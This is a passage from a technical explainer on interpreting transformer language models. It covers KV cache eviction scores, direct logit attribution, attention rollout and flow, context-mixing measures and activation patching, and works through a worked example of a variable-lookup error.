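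*CAOTE* (2025) and *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) score positions by the size of this change. *DropKV* compares its rule with SnapKV, which uses attention weights alone, and with the rule from *CriticalKV*. The table shows average scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks on long texts, with texts of 128,000 tokens and 95% of the cache deleted.

| Model | Full cache | Weight | Weight and length | Change in output |
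|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 85.4 |

Adding length made little difference and slightly lowered Llama's score. Feng and colleagues reported their main result with 40% of the cache remaining, which may explain some of the disagreement. Scoring by the change in output helped all three models, and it helped most on some tasks that resemble the lookup in the code prompt. On one that requires retrieving an item from among many similar ones, Mistral scored 99.6 with the full cache, about 47 with either older rule, and 92.2 with the new one.

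These results come from interventions, unlike the correlations between attention weights and errors, and they are good evidence that weights are an incomplete measure of importance. But they are averages over many prompts and deletions, so they cannot show what one head contributed to one wrong answer.

### From length to direction

Two vectors of the same length can have quite different effects if they point in different directions. In *MomentKV*, Li, Li and Lan (2026) evicted all but 128 of the 4,096 positions in a Llama-3-8B cache, keeping those with the highest accumulated attention. The evicted positions had held less than 8% of the attention on average, but removing them changed the heads' outputs by over 20%. The combined vector from the evicted positions was nearly at right angles to the one from the remaining positions, so increasing the remaining weights could not restore the lost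 direction.

For a wrong answer, the direction of interest is the one that separates the two candidate answers. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final vector with an output vector $u$ that it stores for that token. The answer gap is therefore the dot product of the final vector with $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$, leaving aside the final normalization. Since the final vector is a sum, the same calculation gives each term's share of the gap. For one head and one position $j$, the share is:

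$$g_j = a_{ij}\; t_j \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. The sign of $g_j$ shows whether what the head took from position $j$ favours the right answer (positive) or the wrong one (negative). The sum of $g_j$ over all positions is the head's own contribution to the gap, which is relevant to the second claim in the investigator's sentence, that the head passed on content favouring the wrong answer.

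### Four positions, three rankings

Suppose the code prompt assigns the colours in the opposite order, so that "red" is the current value and the right answer. The answer gap is then "red" minus "blue". The table describes a made-up head at the final position that attends to four earlier positions. For simplicity, the direction $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$ has length 1. The projection is the transformed value vector's component in that direction, which is what the position would add to the gap if its attention weight were 1.

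| Position | Weight | Vector length | Weighted length | Projection | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| Comma | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | +2 | +0.40 |
| "blue" | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | −6 | −0.60 |
| Whole head | 1.00 | | | | −0.14 |

The start token has the largest attention weight. The comma has the longest value vector after weighting, but that vector is at right angles to the gap direction, so it adds nothing to either side. "Blue" contributes the most to the gap, outweighing "red" even though it gets half as much attention. The head as a whole pushes slightly towards "blue", the wrong answer.

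To push towards "red", the right value, this head would need to give it a weight above 0.27 (taking the extra from the comma), nearly three times the weight on "blue". The head actually gives "red" twice the weight of "blue", which would look reassuring on an attention map but is not enough to push towards "red".

The same numbers would mislead in the other direction on the original prompt, where "blue" is right and the model answers "red". An investigator who looked only at the attention map might blame this head for attending to "red", even though it pushes the model slightly towards "blue".

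A position's contribution also differs from the effect of deleting it. The start token contributes only +0.06, but if the head could not attend to it, the other weights would grow by a factor of 2.5 and the head's contribution would go from −0.14 to −0.50. Deleting the comma would change the head's contribution by less than 0.02, even though the comma has the longest weighted vector.

These calculations take the vectors as given, so they do not explain why the vector at "blue" has such a large component in the gap direction. That depends on what earlier layers have written at that position.

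### What direct logit attribution leaves out

A head's contribution to the gap can be small because large terms cancel. In the example, +0.40 and −0.60 nearly offset each other, so a modest shift in attention could change the sign of the total. An investigator who saw only the total, −0.14, would miss this, so it helps to list the positions separately.

Terms can also cancel between heads, when two heads in the same layer read the same position and add long vectors that point in opposite directions. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure what a whole layer takes from a position by adding the heads' weighted vectors and taking the length of the sum. A single head's contribution also has to be compared with the rest of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, as well as its feed-forward networks, and a contribution of −0.14 accounts for very little of a gap of −5.

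Before computing the logits, most models normalize the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. If that divisor is 20, the example head lowers the gap by 0.007 instead of 0.14. Within one run, holding the divisor fixed rescales every contribution equally, so their order stays the same. The divisor may differ between a failed run and a successful one, so contributions that are equal before normalization may have unequal effects on the logits. A component that adds a long vector can also change the divisor, which changes the effect of every other component.

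This method's main limit is that it measures only the direct effect, which is what a component adds to the answer scores with everything downstream held fixed. Later layers also receive the head's output, and the total effect includes any resulting changes in their outputs.

In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well direct estimates predict the effect of deleting entries from the cache of Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked sets of possible deletions by their estimated effect on the model's next-token probabilities, then ran the model with each deletion and measured the actual change, including the responses of later layers. Ranking by the attention on the deleted positions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual change. Ranking by the change in the heads' outputs, as in *CAOTE*, had a correlation of 0.53.

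Their own method projects the changes in the heads' outputs through the final normalization to the logits, without running the later layers. The correlation was 0.67 when they added up the estimates for single deletions and 0.77 when they estimated each set as a whole. In a separate test, leaving out the normalization made the compressed model perform worse.

The direct path thus predicted the real change much better than attention weights did, at least for large sets of deletions. For a single head, the direct effect and the real change can differ completely. A head in a middle layer might add a vector at right angles to the gap direction, which a later head then uses to form its query. The first head's direct effect is zero, even if the later head would have fetched the right value without that vector.

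## Why attention to a position is not attention to a word

An attention map labels its rows and columns with the words of the prompt, but a dark cell in the column for "red" shows attention to the word itself only in the first layer. In every later layer, the heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed, so the vector at "red" may also hold information about other words.

### How words mix

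Suppose a text has three words. Position 2 starts with information about only its own word. In the first layer, a head at position 2 attends to position 1 and adds a transformed value vector from there, so position 2 now holds information from both words. The feed-forward network then processes the combination and may compute something that neither word carried alone.

In the second layer, a head at position 3 attends to position 2. The value vector at position 2 is computed from the combination, so some information about word 1 reaches position 3 even if no head there attended to position 1. That information could also have arrived directly, through a head at position 3 that attended to position 1 in either layer. With dozens of layers and a long prompt, the number of possible routes is enormous.

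Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its walkthrough of the Pythia models. In a language model, it moves information only forward. In the code prompt, "red" comes before "blue", so the vector at "red" can't contain information about "blue". The vector at "blue" can contain information about "red", and the vectors in the filler text and the question can contain information about both.

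### How much of the word remains

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers and lets every position attend in both directions. They first tested whether they could identify a position's original token from its later vectors. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the closest input token from the same text, which averaged 58 tokens. This recovered 93% of the tokens even in the last layer. However, a map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70% when applied to the last two, so BERT keeps a token's identity but changes how it represents that identity.

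They then estimated how much each input word contributes to a later vector:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$, and $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$ in a later layer. The numerator is how sensitive $e_j$ is to a small change in word $i$, and the denominator adds up its sensitivity to every word. The median share for a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the position's own word at 30% of positions.

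These findings are compatible because a vector can keep enough of a word to distinguish it from 57 others while depending mostly on its context. The shares measure sensitivity, so 10.7% doesn't mean that about a tenth of the vector's content is the original word.

More recent work suggests that the finding about identity is less informative than it seems. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models, for almost all parameter values, two different prompts never produce exactly the same vector at the last position. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no matches. In principle, then, the last position's vector identifies the whole prompt. Every position after a word "still contains" that word in this sense, so showing that one of them does explains very little about an error,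 which depends on the information the later layers use.

Brunner and colleagues also found that very different attention weights can produce the same output. Each value vector in a BERT head has 64 entries, so in a text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. For example, if the transformed value vector at position 2 lies halfway between those at positions 1 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give the same output as 0.5, 0 and 0.5, even though the first set gives position 2 the most weight and the second gives it none.

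Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak at the separator token. Effective weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights still form a probability distribution. Because of the ambiguity, two maps can look very different even when everything downstream is the same. This doesn't make an attention map inaccurate, since the model computes only one set of weights in a given run.

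### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to convert attention to positions into attention to words. Their first method, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers. If $W^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, then:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

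The term $0.5\,I$ represents the residual stream and assigns half of each step to the position's own vector. The matrix $R$ gives each input word's share of each final vector.

Suppose that in layer 2, position 3 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 2 and 0.1 to itself. In layer 1, position 2 gave 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, and position 3 attended only to itself. The calculation for position 3 goes backwards:

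1. In layer 2, halving the weights and adding 0.5 for the residual stream leaves 0.45 for position 2 and 0.55 for position 3.
2. In layer 1, the same step makes position 2 a mixture of 0.4 of word 1 and 0.6 of word 2. Position 3 is still entirely word 3.
3. Word 1 therefore gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, word 2 gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and word 3 gets 0.55.

The layer-2 map shows 0.9 for "word 2" and nothing for word 1. Rollout gives word 2 a share of 0.27 and word 1 two thirds as much.

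The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and finds the maximum flow from each word to the final vector. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so word 1 gets 0.4, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.4. Attention flow calculates each word's flow separately, so the results need not sum to 1.

| Share of position 3 after layer 2 | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
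|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rollout with 80% credited to the residual stream | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The raw attention weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. On a sentiment classifier, they compared all three methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were below 0.15.

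Neither rollout nor flow transfers easily to language models. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both would favour early tokens in a model that cannot attend forward, because every later position can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) found that flow required too much computation for large models, and that rollout was poor at marking the relevant words in a question-answering test (an average precision of 23, against 74 for AtMan's own method). Rollout is still in use, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as describing the rollout calculation, not what happens to the model's vectors.

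### Bringing the value vectors back

Rollout corrects for mixing but still uses only the weights. It assumes that every position passes on its content at the same strength, even though the lengths of transformed value vectors vary widely. It also assumes that a head preserves the proportions of any mixture it reads, but a head's value matrix responds to some directions in a vector and ignores others. If the layer-2 head in the example responded only to the directions in which word 1 was written, it would fetch only word 1's content, and rollout would still give word 2 the larger share.

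Rollout credits exactly half of each step to the residual stream, which is another guess. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the split instead in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They divided the output of each attention step, including the residual stream and normalization, into a vector from the position's own input and a vector from the inputs at all other positions. The mixing ratio is the length of the second vector divided by the sum of both lengths. It averaged 19% in BERT and 16% in RoBERTa, a similar model, while rollout's assumption implies nearly 50%. The last row of the table applies a ratio of this size to the example.

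A single layer therefore mixes less than a map of its attention suggests, but the mixing accumulates across layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers replaced 19% of a vector, only about 8% of the original would be left. The amount also ranges from 1% to 61% in BERT, so the average is a poor guide to any one position.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected that length alone ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each position's transformed vector $T_{ij}$ comes to the full output $y_i$:

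$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\big)$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector that accounts for most of the output gets a high score, and a long vector pointing elsewhere can get zero. ALTI scales the scores to sum to 1 and multiplies them across layers, as rollout does. In BERT and two related models, deleting the words ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability more than deleting the words gradient methods chose. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) also includes the rest of the layer after the attention step.

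For language models, the closest successor is Ferrando and Voita's method in *Information Flow Routes* (2024). It starts from the final vector behind one prediction, keeps only the inputs whose ALTI-style score passes a threshold, and repeats this for each input it keeps until it reaches the words. They tried it on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". The routes consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with some general-purpose heads. The method took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

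These methods show much better where a vector's content came from, but they score each input by its contribution to the whole vector, whether or not the next head responds to that contribution. They also take the attention weights as given. Ferrando and Voita's routes could show that "red" reached the final position through a particular head, but not why that head attended there or whether the answer would have changed if it hadn't.

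### Where language models keep content

Researchers have found several places where language models tend to collect information. In the simplest case, the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges at the last piece. For a name or phrase that is the subject of a statement, the information often collects at its last token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) found that, on average across 1,000 factual statements, restoring the vector at this token strongly affected the answer. Exceptions included "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive word was "Madame".

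According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the lower layers build up information about the subject at its position, and attention in later layers extracts the requested attribute. The details vary by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the feed-forward networks do.

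Content can also collect at tokens that mean little by themselves. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) describes how, in a prompt with several worked examples, information about each example collects at its answer label in the early layers, and later layers read it from there. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that information collects at punctuation in a similar way. They identified a direction in the residual stream that represents whether a text is positive or negative. Removing it everywhere reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on movie reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas accounted for nearly half of that loss.

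The vector at a period can encode the words that came before it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its final period in seven language models. The decoder always reproduced simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", with every word in order. For lists of three to five nouns, its accuracy was usually above 85%. As they acknowledge, this experiment doesn't show that the language models themselves use the information at the period.

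Whether a model relies on the vectors at punctuation marks seems to depend on the model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on logic questions and then set vectors to zero at selected positions. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the vectors at periods and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for right answers. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from the prompt lowers scores on two benchmarks, but deletion also changes the text given to the model.

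One position can hold several items at once. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the vectors at the periods. Each vector contained the traits of both the current character and the previous one, in nearly unrelated directions. The model used the previous character's traits to work out who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe could read the answer there. Attention to a period in the second description could therefore retrieve facts about either character, depending on the head.

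Information also moves between positions during a run. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) used pairs of prompts that ask the same question about different entities, and copied vectors from one prompt to the other. Copying the vector at the entity's position changed the answer to match in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4% in the late layers. By then the final position held the information that decided the answer, and copying its vector succeeded in 88 to 97% of cases. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a similar shift when Llama counts forward from a day of the week. Changing the vector at the day's position had little effect after layer 17. An attention map from layer 25 might still show a head attending to that position, but the content there would no longer decide the answer.

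A position can influence a lookup without storing what the model looks up. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from the prompt, and prevented the words around the name from attending to it. The final position could still attend to the name directly, but almost half the time the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave a wrong name or none, and the late layers' attention to the right name had fallen sharply. When the researchers restored that attention to its earlier level, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. The surrounding words mostly did not store the name, but they affected how strongly later layers attended to it. So when a late head attends to the wrong place, the error may have arisen at a position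 that does not stand out in that head's row of the attention map.

### What this means for blaming a lookup

A head can attend to the right place and receive the wrong content. Suppose the model answers "red" on the code prompt, and a late head puts 0.7 of its attention weight on "blue". The attention map looks correct, but in an earlier layer the position of "blue" may have attended to the first assignment and taken in "red" as the value being replaced. If the late head's value matrix responds to that part of the position's vector, the head passes on "red". Changing where the head attends would not help, because it already attends to the right place.

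Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split ordinary words artificially and tested whether Llama-2-7B reassembled them at the last piece. The model reassembled "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". In the second case, its predicted continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A later head that attended to the last piece, where the whole word is normally represented, would read the wrong content.

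They traced such differences by comparing splits that share a last piece. For example, the model reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". Across 6,409 such pairs, they copied the second layer's attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this moved the representation near the end of the model 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Copying the attention patterns made almost no difference, so comparing attention maps would not have revealed the source of this effect.

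A head can also attend to a position that looks irrelevant and receive the right content. If the comma after "blue" already holds the current value of the code, a head that puts most of its weight on that comma is performing the lookup correctly. An investigator who expects attention on "blue" might record this attention as misdirected or dismiss the comma as an attention sink. After a handover like the one in the weekday task, the final position may need to attend only to itself.

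Because positions cannot attend forward, no head can fetch "blue" from a position that comes before it. A head with all of its weight on the first assignment therefore cannot be supplying the right answer. But that head may have no significant effect on the output, and another head may be supplying "blue".

### A lookup that the map does not show

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model whose attention map completely fails to show a working lookup. The model is trained to act as a pointer. Its input contains a row of memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the address of one cell. The model has to output that cell's value.

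The author changed one cell at a time. The output changed to match the addressed cell about 99.5% of the time, and it changed about 0.5% of the time when any other cell was altered. This shows, without examining the model's internals, that the output depends almost entirely on the addressed cell.

With a small memory, the attention maps showed how the model looked up a value: one layer gathered the address, and the next attended sharply to the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the final query put little extra weight on the right cell for most addresses, but the output was still correct. The author then copied the residual stream from an unmodified run into a run with the addressed value flipped, one layer and position at a time. This showed that the value moved from its cell to the output position over several layers.

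Even with these results, the mechanism was hard to describe. The author first thought that one layer refined a lookup begun by earlier layers, and then that each head handled its own share of the addresses. The experiments refuted both ideas. The remaining, vaguer explanation is that the model builds the query in several stages and spreads the retrieval across its parts.

This is a single toy model, and the larger version may be harder to interpret than a typical lookup in a language model. But its attention is diffuse even when it retrieves the right value, so diffuse attention on one of its rare errors would be no reason to blame the lookup.

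## Patching: whether restoring the lookup restores the right answer

Activation patching replaces one internal value in a failed run with the corresponding value from a successful run. If the model then answers correctly, the difference in that value was enough to change the outcome. How much this shows about the cause of the error depends on which prompt the investigator used for the successful run, which value they copied and how they measured the change.

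### The procedure

Suppose the model answers "red" to the code prompt but correctly answers "blue" when the first line assigns a different variable, as in "door = red ... code = blue. What is the code?". The two prompts differ by one word and have the same number of tokens, so their positions correspond. The investigator then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the successful prompt and save its internal values.
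2. Run it on the failed prompt and record the answer gap.
3. Run it on the failed prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value and let all later layers run normally.
4. Compare the new answer gap with the one from step 2.
5. Repeat for the other components.

Patching a component measures its total effect, because later layers can respond to the change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then narrowing down to heads. Path patching, the finest version, lets the copied value reach only one later component, so it can show whether a head affects the answer directly or only through another head.

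### How much of the gap a patch restores

The usual measure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here $g$ is the answer gap. Suppose it is −2 in the failed run and +4 in the successful run, a difference of 6. A patch that raises the gap to +1 moves it by 3, so recovery is 50%, and the model gives the right answer. If the patch raises the gap only to −0.5, recovery is 25% and the answer is still wrong.

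With these numbers, the answer becomes right once recovery passes 33%. If the gaps were −5 and +1, recovery would have to pass 83%. An investigator should therefore report whether the patch corrected the answer as well as the recovery percentage, because the percentage alone does not show this.

A patch may identify part of the cause even if the answer stays wrong. Suppose the gap is −2 and patching any one of four heads raises it by 0.75. No single patch corrects the answer, but patching any three heads together does, by bringing the gap to +0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers who use all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy can miss contributors like these, or credit only the one that pushes the gap past the threshold.

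The answer gap can also mislead. Suppose "blue" has a logit of 10 and "red" has 12, and a patch scrambles the vector so badly that both fall to 5, no higher than many unrelated words. The gap rises from −2 to 0, which counts as 33% recovery even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately as well.

Measuring the right answer's probability instead can miss heads that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 Small on the names task, where the right ending for "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is "Mary". Two heads are known to work against the right name. In the runs that received patches, the right name's probability was only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Probability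 revealed only one of the two heads, while the difference in logits revealed both.

### Choosing the matched prompt

Patching can only find components whose values differ between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Pairing the code prompt with "door = red" traces the effect of "red" being an old value of the same variable. This comparison would probably miss a component that handles both prompts equally badly.

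In the names task, Zhang and Nanda looked for three "name mover" heads, which earlier researchers had found copying the right name to the end of the sentence. When the prompts differed in the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three. When the prompts differed in the two names at the start, almost every version of the method found all three. Whether a head stands out may therefore depend on the pair of prompts used.

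Some researchers have created the failed run by adding random noise to the vectors of important words. Zhang and Nanda found that this disrupts the model in ways that swapping a word does not. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping a name kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while adding noise made the name movers split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). An investigator who already has a real error to explain should therefore look for a natural prompt that succeeds and is as similar as possible to the one that failed.

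### Patching in each direction

An investigator can also copy a value from the failed run into the successful one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. This tests whether the good value was necessary to maintain the right answer. The usual direction, which they call denoising, tests whether the good value is sufficient to restore that answer.

The results can be completely different. Suppose two heads in the same layer can fetch "blue", and both fetch "red" in the failed run:

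| How the answer depends on the heads | Good value into the failed run | Bad value into the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Both must fetch "blue" | Patching either alone has no effect | Patching either alone breaks the answer |
| One fetching "blue" is enough | Patching either alone repairs the answer | Patching either alone has no effect |

Denoising one head at a time would miss both heads in the first case, and noising would miss both in the second.

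Even together, the two tests do not rule out that another component would have produced the same error. Noising shows only that the successful run depended on this head's good output, not that the failed run depended on its bad output. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary or the only one that could change it.

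### Patching the parts of a lookup

Copying a head's entire output cannot distinguish a head that attended to the wrong place from one that received the wrong content. To separate these, the investigator can copy the parts of the computation individually:

| Copied from the successful run | What a repaired answer supports |
|---|---|
| Query at the final position | The vector at the final position led the head to the wrong match |
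| Keys at earlier positions | The vectors at those positions made the wrong one match best |
| Attention pattern | The head attended to the wrong place, and this affected the answer |
| Values at earlier positions | The head received the wrong content from the places it attended to |
| Head output | Attention, content or both were at fault |

The pattern patch tests the investigator's first claim, that the head attended to the wrong place, and the value patch tests the second, that it passed on the wrong content. Because both measure the final answer, they also test whether the head's contribution still affects the answer after the later layers. In some models, heads share components. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each group of four heads shares keys and values, so replacing those affects all four heads.

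A head can also have both faults at once. For example, a hypothetical head might put weights of 0.7 on "red" and 0.3 on "blue" in the failed run, but 0.1 and 0.9 in the successful one. With a weight of 1, the "red" position would add −4 to the answer gap in both runs. The "blue" position would add +4 in the successful run but −1 in the failed run, where it has picked up information about "red".

| Attention pattern | Values | Head's contribution to the gap |
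|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | −3.1 |
| Successful | Failed | −1.3 |
| Failed | Successful | −1.6 |
| Successful | Successful | +3.2 |

Correcting the pattern alone raises the contribution by 1.8, and correcting the values alone raises it by 1.5. Correcting both raises it by 6.3, far more than the sum of the separate effects. An investigator who patched only the pattern would find that the head still favoured "red" and might wrongly conclude that its attention hardly mattered.

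If patching the query repairs the answer, the cause may lie in earlier layers, which produced the vector the query was computed from. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" made the name movers attend to "John". Restoring the values of some earlier heads, known as S-inhibition heads, returned the name movers' attention almost to its original pattern and fully restored the difference in logits. The name movers' attention changed more strikingly, but that change resulted from what the earlier heads passed on.

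### Any eight of sixteen heads

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) used patching to repair a well-known mistake. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly chose 9.11 when asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in a "Q: ... A:" format, but correctly chose 9.8 in a simpler format that ended with "Answer:". The task is a comparison rather than a lookup, but the same problems of interpretation arise.

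Varying formatting tokens' share of layer 10's attention output between 40% and 60% did not affect the error, although that share was higher in the failing formats (75.6%) than in the working one (59.4%). Sandoval read each layer's vector as though it were the final one, and found that the two runs clearly diverged at layer 25. Copying the whole layer's vectors there produced gibberish, but copying only the attention output in layer 10, long before the divergence was visible, corrected the error.

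Layer 10 has 32 heads. According to the paper's main account, patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repaired the answer. Patching seven or fewer never did, nor did patching any set of odd-numbered heads. Patching in the opposite direction, from the failing format to the working one, caused the error.

If this is right, there are 12,870 sets of eight heads that can repair the answer. The even heads from 0 to 14 and the even heads from 16 to 30 are two such sets with no head in common. No particular head is needed for the repair, so blaming any one of them for the error would be arbitrary. The experiment could at most locate the error in the even heads of layer 10 as a group.

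The evidence that patching restores the right answer is much weaker than the reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials suggest. Sandoval ran the same question each time at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable token, so the trials amount to little more than one observation repeated 1,000 times. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error in the "Q: ... A:" format, and the patch fixed one of them.

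The paper also contradicts itself on important details. A table lists a 0% success rate for single heads, but a figure shows 100% for each even-numbered head on its own. The text describes copying attention outputs in some places and attention patterns in others, which test different claims. The prompts also had different lengths, so copying values between positions with the same number may have paired unrelated words. Since nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd ones, the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

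### Why a repair does not identify a unique cause

Patching a single head may restore the right answer even if the error arose earlier, because the patched-in value comes from a run in which the earlier steps worked. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a simple model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. If the head fails, patching the neuron alone still restores "Prize".

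The later the patch, the more likely it is to carry the answer itself instead of correcting the lookup. In the extreme case, copying the successful run's final-position vector after the last layer always produces that run's answer, whatever caused the error, so it doesn't help explain the error.

An investigator can check whether a patch repairs the lookup or carries the answer across by copying from a successful prompt with a different answer, such as "code = green ... code = gold. What is the code?". Suppose the investigator copies a head's query from this run into the failed one, where the right answer is "blue". If the model now answers "blue", the query has redirected the lookup to the right place in the failed prompt. If it answers "gold", the patch has carried the answer across. Copying the head's whole output would probably favour "gold" even if the lookup had been the problem, because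 that output contains what the head fetched.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new prompts and control patches from unrelated states. Control patches are especially useful when investigating a single error. If copying an arbitrary head's output corrects the answer just as well, patching gives no more reason to blame the suspected lookup than to blame that head.

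### Dormant pathways

A vector contains many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch can produce this answer through a pathway the model was not using.

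Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x) \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. Let the failed run have $x = 1$ and the successful run $x = 5$, and patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, and the patch spreads this difference equally between the two units:

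$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1) \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

The output is exactly what the successful run would give, although $h_3$ has not changed. The unit $h_1$ differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ can affect the output but is always zero in ordinary runs. A direction that combines the two units seems to carry the number, even though neither unit does so in an ordinary run.

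Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 on the names task, in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed the model does use, so they do not reject the method entirely.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling such results illusions. They see them as facts about how networks spread information across units. They show that the test Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions would also reject $h_3$, the unit that carries the number. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the next layer responds to, which for $h_3$ reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

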